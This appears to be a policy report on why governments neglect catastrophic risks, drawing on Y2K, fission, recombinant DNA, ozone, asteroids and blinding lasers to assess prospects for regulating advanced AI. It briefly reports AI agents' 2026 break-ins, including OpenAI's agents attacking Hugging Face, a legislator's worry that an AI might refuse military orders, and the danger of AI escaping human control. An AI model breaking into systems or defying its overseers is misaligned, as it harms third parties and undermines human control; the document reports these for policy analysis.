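The interviews also don't make clear whether officials mainly lack time or a reason to act. Nathan and Hyams suspect that officials often neglect catastrophic risks almost by accident, because they are busy. If so, legislators could fix much of the problem by hiring more staff. Extra staff would help much less if politicians gain nothing from preventing disasters, and research on American elections suggests this is often true.

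### Voters reward relief

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal spending on natural disasters with county-level results in the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party did better at the next election in counties that received more disaster relief, but Healy and Malhotra detected no such gain in counties that received more money to prepare for disasters.

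Researchers looked at how much damage counties suffered after getting money for disaster preparation, and estimated that each dollar saved about $15 in future damage. This figure is rough, since counties that seek such money may be better run in other ways. But even if the saving were a third as large, preparation would be an excellent investment. Yet the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and only about $200 million on preparation.

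A president with $100 million to spend before an election could use it for disaster relief, which would go to people who know they have received it. Spending it on preparation instead might save $1.5 billion, but much of the saving would come after the president had left office, and nobody could identify the houses that would otherwise have flooded.

People can see a relief cheque, but they can't easily tell whether a new flood barrier was necessary or was a favour to a construction company. Sean Gailmard and John Patty used a mathematical model to show that sensible voters might therefore give politicians little credit for prevention. This is an alternative to Healy and Malhotra's earlier explanation that voters are myopic. If it is right, independent audits might do more to encourage prevention than telling people to think long term.

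Floods and storms happen often enough for a government to build a reputation for handling them well. Politicians probably have less incentive to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened, because doing so may impose burdens on voters who never believed it would happen. But politicians care about more than votes. After hurricanes, some members of Congress backed environmental bills even though those who did so tended to lose votes.

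### The millennium bug

When prevention works, it can look like a waste of money. People often call this the prevention paradox, although the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose coined the term to describe how a measure can do a lot of good for a population while offering little to each person who takes part.

The usual example is the year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. Experts warned that banks, power grids and air traffic control could fail. By common estimates, governments and companies worldwide spent several hundred billion dollars on checks and repairs, including about $100 billion in the United States. Very little went wrong when the date changed.

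The Y2K bug did cause some failures. The Pentagon temporarily lost the ability to process images from some of its spy satellites. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated pregnant women's ages, so more than 150 of them got the wrong result from a test for Down's syndrome. These faults show that the problem was real, but not that it would have caused a disaster if left unfixed.

Sceptics such as the Australian economist John Quiggin pointed out that some countries, including Italy, had made much less effort to prepare for the Y2K bug and fared about as well. Many small businesses had also done little. The sceptics argued that waiting to repair most systems until they failed would have been cheaper. Defenders of the preparations replied that these countries depended less on old software and benefited from repairs that American suppliers had already made to products sold everywhere.

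Both sides are probably partly right. Engineers found serious faults in banking and payment systems before 2000, and leaving them unfixed would have been reckless. But much of the money spent checking lifts and other equipment with built-in chips was probably wasted.

A quiet New Year could not settle the dispute by itself. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that the bug would cause a disaster without repairs, and a 90% chance that the repairs would prevent it. After the quiet night, the chance that the danger had been real would still be

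(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%

Someone who gave the repairs only a 10% chance of working should have dropped to 9%. The more people trusted the repairs, the less they could learn from the fact that nothing happened. Comparisons with Italy were therefore useful, despite their faults. If governments restrict AI worldwide and no catastrophe follows, there will be no country without restrictions to use as a comparison.

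Y2K also shows that governments can prioritize preventing a disaster that has never happened. It helped that everyone knew the deadline, programmers knew what to fix, and each company was responsible for its own computers. By contrast, nobody knows when humans might lose control of AI or has a proven way to prevent it, and it isn't clear who in government is responsible.

### Whose problem is it?

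At the House roundtable in April 2026, Eli Crane asked about "engineering our own destruction", but most of his colleagues had other worries. According to an account on Rep. Dave Min's office website, one member feared that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots, and another asked about fake pornography. A third worried that an AI model might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces kill, and a fourth raised AI's energy demand and its use in the war with Iran. The member who opened the meeting later asked how districts could attract AI companies.

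These are all reasonable questions, but different committees in Congress handle them. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he didn't "have faith in this institution" to set sensible rules, and imagined the house being on fire in ten years.

When the White House published a plan for AI legislation in March, the chairs of the House Energy and Commerce, Judiciary, and Science committees had to promise jointly to act on it (House Judiciary Committee, *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework*, 2026). The attack on Hugging Face drew the attention of still more committees. A House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI for a briefing in August. In September, Josh Hawley's Senate subcommittee on disaster management opened its investigation, and the chairman of the House Science Committee issued a statement after a briefing on an AI agent incident (House Science Committee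 Republicans, *Artificial Intelligence*).

Several committees may notice more than a single committee would, and one unsympathetic chair can't keep the subject from being considered. But each committee can also assume that another will write the law. Even a bill with well-known sponsors can stall. In mid-September, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were still pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

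Responsibility within the executive branch is also unsettled. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models for the government, but in June 2026 a House panel was still working on a bill to give it a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Without that basis, a new administration could more easily close or redirect the office. Some of the security professionals surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues complained that the government had no process for deciding how to respond if someone spotted a sign of losing control of AI.

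One solution is a committee that deals only with AI. FedScoop's *California Republican looks to codify NAIRR, establish select committee on AI* reports that Jay Obernolte, who had helped lead a House task force on AI, named creating one as a priority. House Democrats set up a commission in December 2025. Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025) reports that it had three co-chairs, plus the senior Democrats from the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee. Including them gave the existing committees a stake in the work, but a one-party commission can't pass a bill.

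Interest grew after September. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a think tank, proposed a committee of both chambers to deal with the danger of AI that automates AI research. *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026) reports that Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, called for an immediate pause on advanced AI development on 7 December. The same day, Slotkin (2026) wrote on Substack that the first step was a joint committee with "full power to pass laws", like the one Congress created for nuclear energy in the 1940s.

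The power to write legislation would make a big difference, because most select committees can only investigate and recommend. The House select committee on global warming, which existed from 2007 to 2011, held dozens of hearings but could not write laws. Republicans closed it when they took control of the House. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, founded in 1946, could send bills to both chambers. The law required the government to keep it fully informed about government nuclear work, and the committee's members became experts.

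They also became champions of nuclear power, and critics accused them of neglecting its dangers. Congress abolished the committee in 1977 and divided its work among other committees. A joint committee on AI could also come to favor the industry it oversees, since companies would need to win over only one small group of legislators. Creating it would also mean taking authority from the chairs of existing committees, who seldom give it up willingly. That was presumably easier in 1946, when Congress had just seen what atomic bombs did to two cities.

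## When governments acted before a catastrophe

Congress created its atomic energy committee a year after Hiroshima, which fits the common claim that governments act only after a disaster. Several of the policymakers Nathan and Hyams interviewed believed this claim. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists about a dozen events, from nuclear accidents to the cloning of Dolly the sheep, along with any policies that followed. But a list of events can't show how often governments act when no such event has occurred.

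Governments have sometimes acted before a disaster, as with the swine flu vaccinations of 1976 and the repairs for the millennium bug. Five other cases help explain what made early action possible: nuclear fission, genetic engineering, the ozone layer, asteroids and blinding lasers.

### Fission: a letter and a calculation

In January 1939 physicists announced that uranium atoms could split and release a great deal of energy. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* describes how slowly the American government responded. In March the physicist Enrico Fermi briefed the Navy, which asked him to keep it informed. In October Alexander Sachs took President Roosevelt a letter from Albert Einstein. This achieved a little more, because the first report of Roosevelt's new uranium committee named an atomic bomb as a possibility.

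The committee then received $6,000 from the Army and Navy in February 1940. When it met in April, its members knew that a large part of a research institute in Berlin had switched to uranium research, but they decided to wait for more measurements. By November researchers had spent about $3,200 of the money on graphite and cadmium. By November 1941 the government had approved 16 uranium projects worth about $300,000 in total, while a single radar laboratory had a budget of several million dollars.

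Roosevelt's officials had some excuse for not doing more at first. In his 1939 letter to Roosevelt, Einstein called an atomic bomb conceivable but far from certain, and thought it might be too heavy for an aircraft to carry. He didn't estimate how much uranium it would need or what it would cost.

In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls (1940), two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that about a pound of uranium-235, the rarer form of the metal, would explode with the force of 1,000 tons of dynamite. They admitted that this amount, the critical size, depended on theory that nobody had confirmed. But they said that separating a small sample would settle the matter, and asked the government to pay for at least that. They had no evidence that Germany was building a bomb, but they thought it might be, since all the relevant data were in print.

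The Frisch–Peierls memorandum underestimated the critical mass of uranium-235 by a factor of about 100. The mistake made a bomb look much easier to build than it was, and British officials might have been less interested if the figure had been correct.

Britain set up a group of scientists, the MAUD Committee, to study whether a uranium bomb was possible. In the summer of 1941 the committee reported that its members had begun with "more skepticism than belief" but now thought a bomb was practicable (MAUD Committee, 1941). It estimated that a bomb would need about 25 pounds of uranium-235 and could be ready by the end of 1943, and that a plant to make three a month would cost about £5 million. To show what such a bomb would do, the committee described the explosion of a munitions ship in Halifax, Canada, in 1917, which had destroyed almost everything within three-quarters of a mile. It conceded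 that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, because a piece of uranium below the critical size doesn't explode.

The US Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* credits the British report of that name with reviving the American atomic bomb effort, because it contained actual plans and US officials trusted the scientists behind it. Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, took the findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. According to the department's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told him to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to start production. An American review then estimated that separating the uranium would cost $50–100 million. Roosevelt approved its findings on 19 January 1942, six weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The whole project cost about $2 billion.

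A calculation probably does persuade officials better than a famous name, but the two warnings also reached Roosevelt in very different circumstances. When he met Sachs in 1939, the war in Europe was six weeks old. By October 1941, France had fallen and the United States was close to entering the war.

Fear of a rival mattered too. Compton argued in *Report of the Uranium Committee* that the country "must not risk giving an enemy nation the advantage" of using fission first. The fear of Germany turned out to be unfounded. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes that the German programme never got beyond the laboratory and had foundered by mid-1942, though the Americans learned this only late in the war. The physicists were right that a bomb was possible, and the government acted on their warning by building one. This precedent is discouraging for people who hope that an early warning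 will lead governments to hold back a technology.

### Recombinant DNA: scientists restrain themselves

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and another biologist, Robert Pollack, worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment. Within two years other researchers had found an easy way to move genes between species, known as recombinant DNA, and nobody knew which combinations were dangerous. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to stop the most worrying experiments until they could meet to discuss them.

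About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, with some lawyers and journalists, to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA research. As far as anyone knew, the research had not made anyone ill. The scientists agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that depended on how risky each experiment seemed. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of America's medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines. The guidelines banned a few kinds of experiment and required special laboratories for others.

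The rules slowed research on tumour viruses for several years. In 1978 a Harvard team flew to Porton Down, a British military research site, because it had a laboratory secure enough for their work on the human insulin gene.

Meanwhile, scientists tested whether the danger was real. At the NIH, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria, which were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began to relax its guidelines substantially in 1979 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s, without the epidemics that people had feared.

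James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter but later called the whole exercise a mistake. He had a point, since the precautions probably prevented little or no harm. But nobody knew that in 1975, and the precautions were a fairly small burden and easy to reverse. Scientists also had a way to find out whether they could stop taking them, something Russell Alexander asked for without success in the swine flu affair.

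Asilomar is a weaker example of government foresight than it seems. Researchers acted before the government did, and the NIH guidelines applied only to recipients of NIH funding. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on the subject but passed none. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda, and the Soviet Union later used genetic engineering in its secret weapons programme.

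### Banning spray cans on a theory

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, foam and spray cans because they were cheap and non-toxic and did not burn. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs were dangerous because they were so stable. The chemicals last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and releases chlorine. According to Albritton's *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, one fragment of chlorine can destroy up to 10,000 molecules of ozone, the gas that protects life on the ground from ultraviolet radiation. With less ozone, more people would get skin cancer.

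U.S. regulators acted against CFCs before anyone had observed any loss of ozone. An article in the magazine Resources reports that in September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences expected CFCs to destroy about 7% of the ozone layer in the long run. The expected loss so far was about 0.5%, which was impossible to detect because ozone levels naturally varied by up to 5% in either direction. The academy thought regulators could safely wait two years for better data, and estimated that the delay would cause perhaps fewer than five deaths a year, more than a century later. Federal agencies still announced plans within a month to phase out CFC sprays.

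The agencies were stricter than their scientific advisers, perhaps because the policy cost little. Over half the CFCs used in America went into spray cans, and manufacturers could switch most of the cans to other gases or pumps. Many customers had already stopped buying CFC sprays. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reports that CFC emissions from spray cans had fallen from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977.

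Congress also lowered the burden of proof. A 1977 law let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer and endanger health (Benedick 2005, in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*). The agency did not have to prove that the harm was happening.

The early ban dealt with the easier part of the problem by almost eliminating CFCs from American spray cans, but it did not stop companies from finding other uses for them. By 1985 the country was using more CFCs than it had before 1974, according to EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993).

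### Did the ozone hole produce the treaty?

In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. No model had predicted this. American and Japanese satellites had measured the drop too, but engineers had programmed the computers to reject readings so far below the expected range. In September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s.

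Governments signed the Vienna Convention, a treaty on ozone research and cooperation, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole, although AI Impacts credits the hole with the convention. Many people also assume that the hole frightened governments into signing the later Montreal Protocol, and IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* tells the story roughly that way.

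Benedick says that the negotiators of the Montreal Protocol deliberately ignored the Antarctic ozone hole. By his account, most scientists considered it an anomaly that might have had a natural cause, and the treaty rested on unproven theory. Albritton, a government atmospheric scientist, confirms that the hole was not part of the official case for the treaty. Delegates relied instead on forecasts that the world would lose about 10% of its ozone in less than 75 years if CFC emissions kept growing by 3% a year. Even if countries froze their emissions, the models predicted losses of 4% at the latitude of New York and 7% at that of Oslo.

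Historians doubt that delegates could ignore the ozone hole, even though the talks officially excluded it. Grevsmühl and Briday (2023) write in *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy* that it was excluded partly because new findings from Antarctica might have undermined the whole negotiation. But NASA's colourful maps of the hole had been on television since late 1985, and the NASA scientist Robert Watson showed delegates pictures of it. One delegate compared the exclusion to a judge telling a jury to disregard a remark, and said "it's in their brain". Robert Reinstein, Benedick's deputy at Montreal, called the hole "one of the big events affecting the negotiations" in an interview published by ADST, an oral history archive for diplomats.

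These recollections date from after scientists had proved that CFCs caused the hole, which may have made the hole seem more important in hindsight. Benedick, however, may prefer a story about far-sighted diplomats. The dates are more informative. The American spray can ban and the decision to negotiate limits on CFCs both came before the discovery, so the hole cannot have started the process. But the Vienna Convention, which also came before the discovery, did not limit CFCs. The limits came afterwards, in the Montreal Protocol.

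Several things could have changed governments' minds in those two and a half years: the ozone hole, the renewed growth in emissions, a huge international review of the science, or the American industry's decision in 1986 to accept controls. An article in The Option Space argues that the hole created urgency, but that this led to action only because institutions and substitutes for CFCs were ready. That seems about right. Without the hole, governments would probably still have agreed on a treaty, but perhaps a weaker one.

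In March 1988 an international panel reported that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone hole and that ozone had already thinned over North America, Europe and Asia. Two years later governments agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and they later moved the date to 1996. Officially, their earlier agreement to halve CFC use had been based on a forecast, but they agreed to the phase-out because of proof that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer.

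Businesses had expected the change to be very expensive, but it cost much less. AT&T, for instance, found it could clean circuit boards with a solvent made from citrus fruit. Because CFCs also warm the planet, the treaty may have had a larger benefit too. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (Andersen, Rockström and colleagues, 2025) credits it with delaying climate tipping points.

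### Asteroids: a disaster on another planet

Large asteroids have hit the Earth before, but none has caused a global catastrophe in recorded history. In 1992 a NASA panel proposed a network of six telescopes to look for dangerous ones. The network would have cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and Congress did not fund it.

In July 1994, more than 20 fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crashed into Jupiter, leaving dark scars, some as wide as the Earth. Astronomers had predicted the collision a year in advance, so telescopes all over the world were pointed at Jupiter. That same week, a House committee told NASA to plan how to find most of the asteroids and comets near Earth that were more than a kilometre wide. In 1998, NASA committed to finding 90% of them.

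Congress was again responding to an event, although this one had hurt nobody. The search cost only a few million dollars a year at first. Astronomers think a kilometre-wide asteroid hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years. If each impact killed a billion people, the average would be 2,000 deaths a year. Finding an asteroid decades before it hit might give people time to push it off course.

By 2011 NASA had found more than 90% of these large asteroids, and none of those it found was going to hit the Earth in the next century. The search alone eliminated much of the estimated risk. False alarms were also easy to correct. In March 1998 an astronomer announced that an asteroid about a mile wide might hit the Earth in 2028, but the next day others found old photographs of it, recalculated its orbit and ruled out a collision.

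NASA has had less success with smaller asteroids, which are harder to see. In 2005 Congress told it to find 90% of those wider than 140 metres by 2020 but never provided enough money, and NASA missed the deadline by a wide margin.

### Blinding lasers: giving up a weapon few armies needed

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on laser weapons designed to blind people, and the Red Cross then spent several years consulting eye doctors and weapons experts. The danger was easy to demonstrate, because lasers had already damaged people's eyes in accidents. By 1995 a Chinese company was advertising a portable blinding laser at arms fairs, and the US Army was developing lasers that could blind people. The American government opposed a ban but changed its mind that September, under pressure from Human Rights Watch and members of Congress. In October governments agreed to ban lasers specifically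 designed to cause permanent blindness.

Governments gave up very little when they banned blinding laser weapons. Armies already had many other ways to disable an enemy, and commanders didn't want their own soldiers blinded. The ban still allows lasers that measure distance, guide bombs or dazzle people temporarily, and it does not require inspections. Campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite it as a precedent, but many armed forces want autonomous weapons much more than they ever wanted blinding lasers. Blinding is a horrible injury but not a catastrophic risk, so the case is better evidence about banning a technology early than about preventing a disaster.

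### How far AI resembles these cases

| | Could people calculate or test the mechanism? | Partial example elsewhere | Cost of early action | Who had to act | Rival who might gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | Calculated, but no small-scale test | Halifax explosion, for the blast only | Tiny at first, then about $2 billion | One government | Germany |
| Recombinant DNA | Tested within a few years | None | Delays and special laboratories | A few hundred researchers and their funders | Other laboratories |
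| Ozone | Calculated roughly, measured later | Antarctic hole | Low for sprays, higher for other uses | A few producers and about two dozen governments | Countries outside the treaty |
| Asteroids | Calculated precisely | Comet hitting Jupiter | A few million dollars a year | One agency | None |
| Blinding lasers | Tested | Accidental eye injuries | Low | Several dozen governments | Other armies, slightly |
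| Advanced AI | Partly tested in current models, with no good theory of future ones | AI agents' break-ins of 2026 | Low for testing and reporting, very high for a pause | A few leading companies and at least two governments | Rival companies and countries |

AI compares worst with the earlier cases on how well researchers understand the mechanism of harm. They can test today's models, much as Rowe and Martin tested bacteria, but they have no equation for when a future system would escape human control. Small tests can also mislead. A piece of uranium just under the critical size is harmless, and Benedick points out that chlorine levels over Antarctica tripled with no visible effect on ozone before the sudden collapse. Nobody knows whether AI has a similar threshold, but if it does, weaker systems could pass every test and reveal little about stronger ones.

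The break-ins of 2026 are a better partial example for officials than any they had for fission or recombinant DNA. They most resemble the ozone hole, because everyone agrees that they happened but not on what caused them. Governments tightened the ozone treaty quickly once scientists had established the hole's cause. This is only one case, but it suggests that explaining why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face could do more to change policy than another break-in would.

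Most early action in these cases cost little. By that standard, rules on testing AI and reporting incidents look achievable, whereas a pause looks much harder. According to Dialogue Earth, Congress dealt first with the uses of CFCs that had ready substitutes and left the harder ones for later. It isn't clear how this would work for advanced AI, because the ability that customers pay for is often the same ability that worries people, whereas a refrigerator can keep food cold without CFCs. The spray can ban also suggests that easy measures may not be enough, since American CFC use recovered within a decade.

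The small number of companies is more encouraging. Five companies made CFCs in bulk in the United States in 1978, and only a handful can now build the most advanced AI. GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* quotes an interviewee as saying that "it's easier to get 20 people to agree than 200". But once a company releases a model for download, anyone with suitable computers can use it, and the company cannot recall it.

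Rivalry between countries is the biggest obstacle. The ozone negotiators faced a version of it, because a country that stayed out of the treaty could keep making cheaper refrigerators and take business from those that joined. So they banned trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty and threatened to restrict products that contained them. Reinstein says the aim was to show countries such as South Korea that staying out would not pay. Governments could try something similar with AI by refusing to sell advanced chips to countries that rejected common limits. But a country that expected AI to bring it military dominance would give up much more by joining than a country that exported refrigerators. In this respect AI is closer to fission, which the American government developed faster because it feared a rival.

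Five cases are too few to show which of these features matter most, especially since all five were chosen because somebody acted. A fair test would include warnings that governments ignored or acted on too slowly. Climate change is the natural comparison with ozone. Scientists could calculate both dangers, so that alone cannot be enough to make governments act in time. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, explains the difference by calling ozone a "tame" problem and climate change a "wicked" one. Broadly, a tame problem has a clear definition and a workable solution, while people disagree even about how to define a wicked problem. Replacing a few chemicals was also much easier than replacing coal and oil.

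Acting before a catastrophe isn't always wise. The invasion of Iraq was also early action, but the weapons it was meant to remove did not exist. The gut bacteria feared at Asilomar may never have been able to cause an epidemic, and Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. Ozone is the only one of the five cases where governments accepted large costs to restrict something useful, and later measurements showed that the danger was real and worse than forecast.
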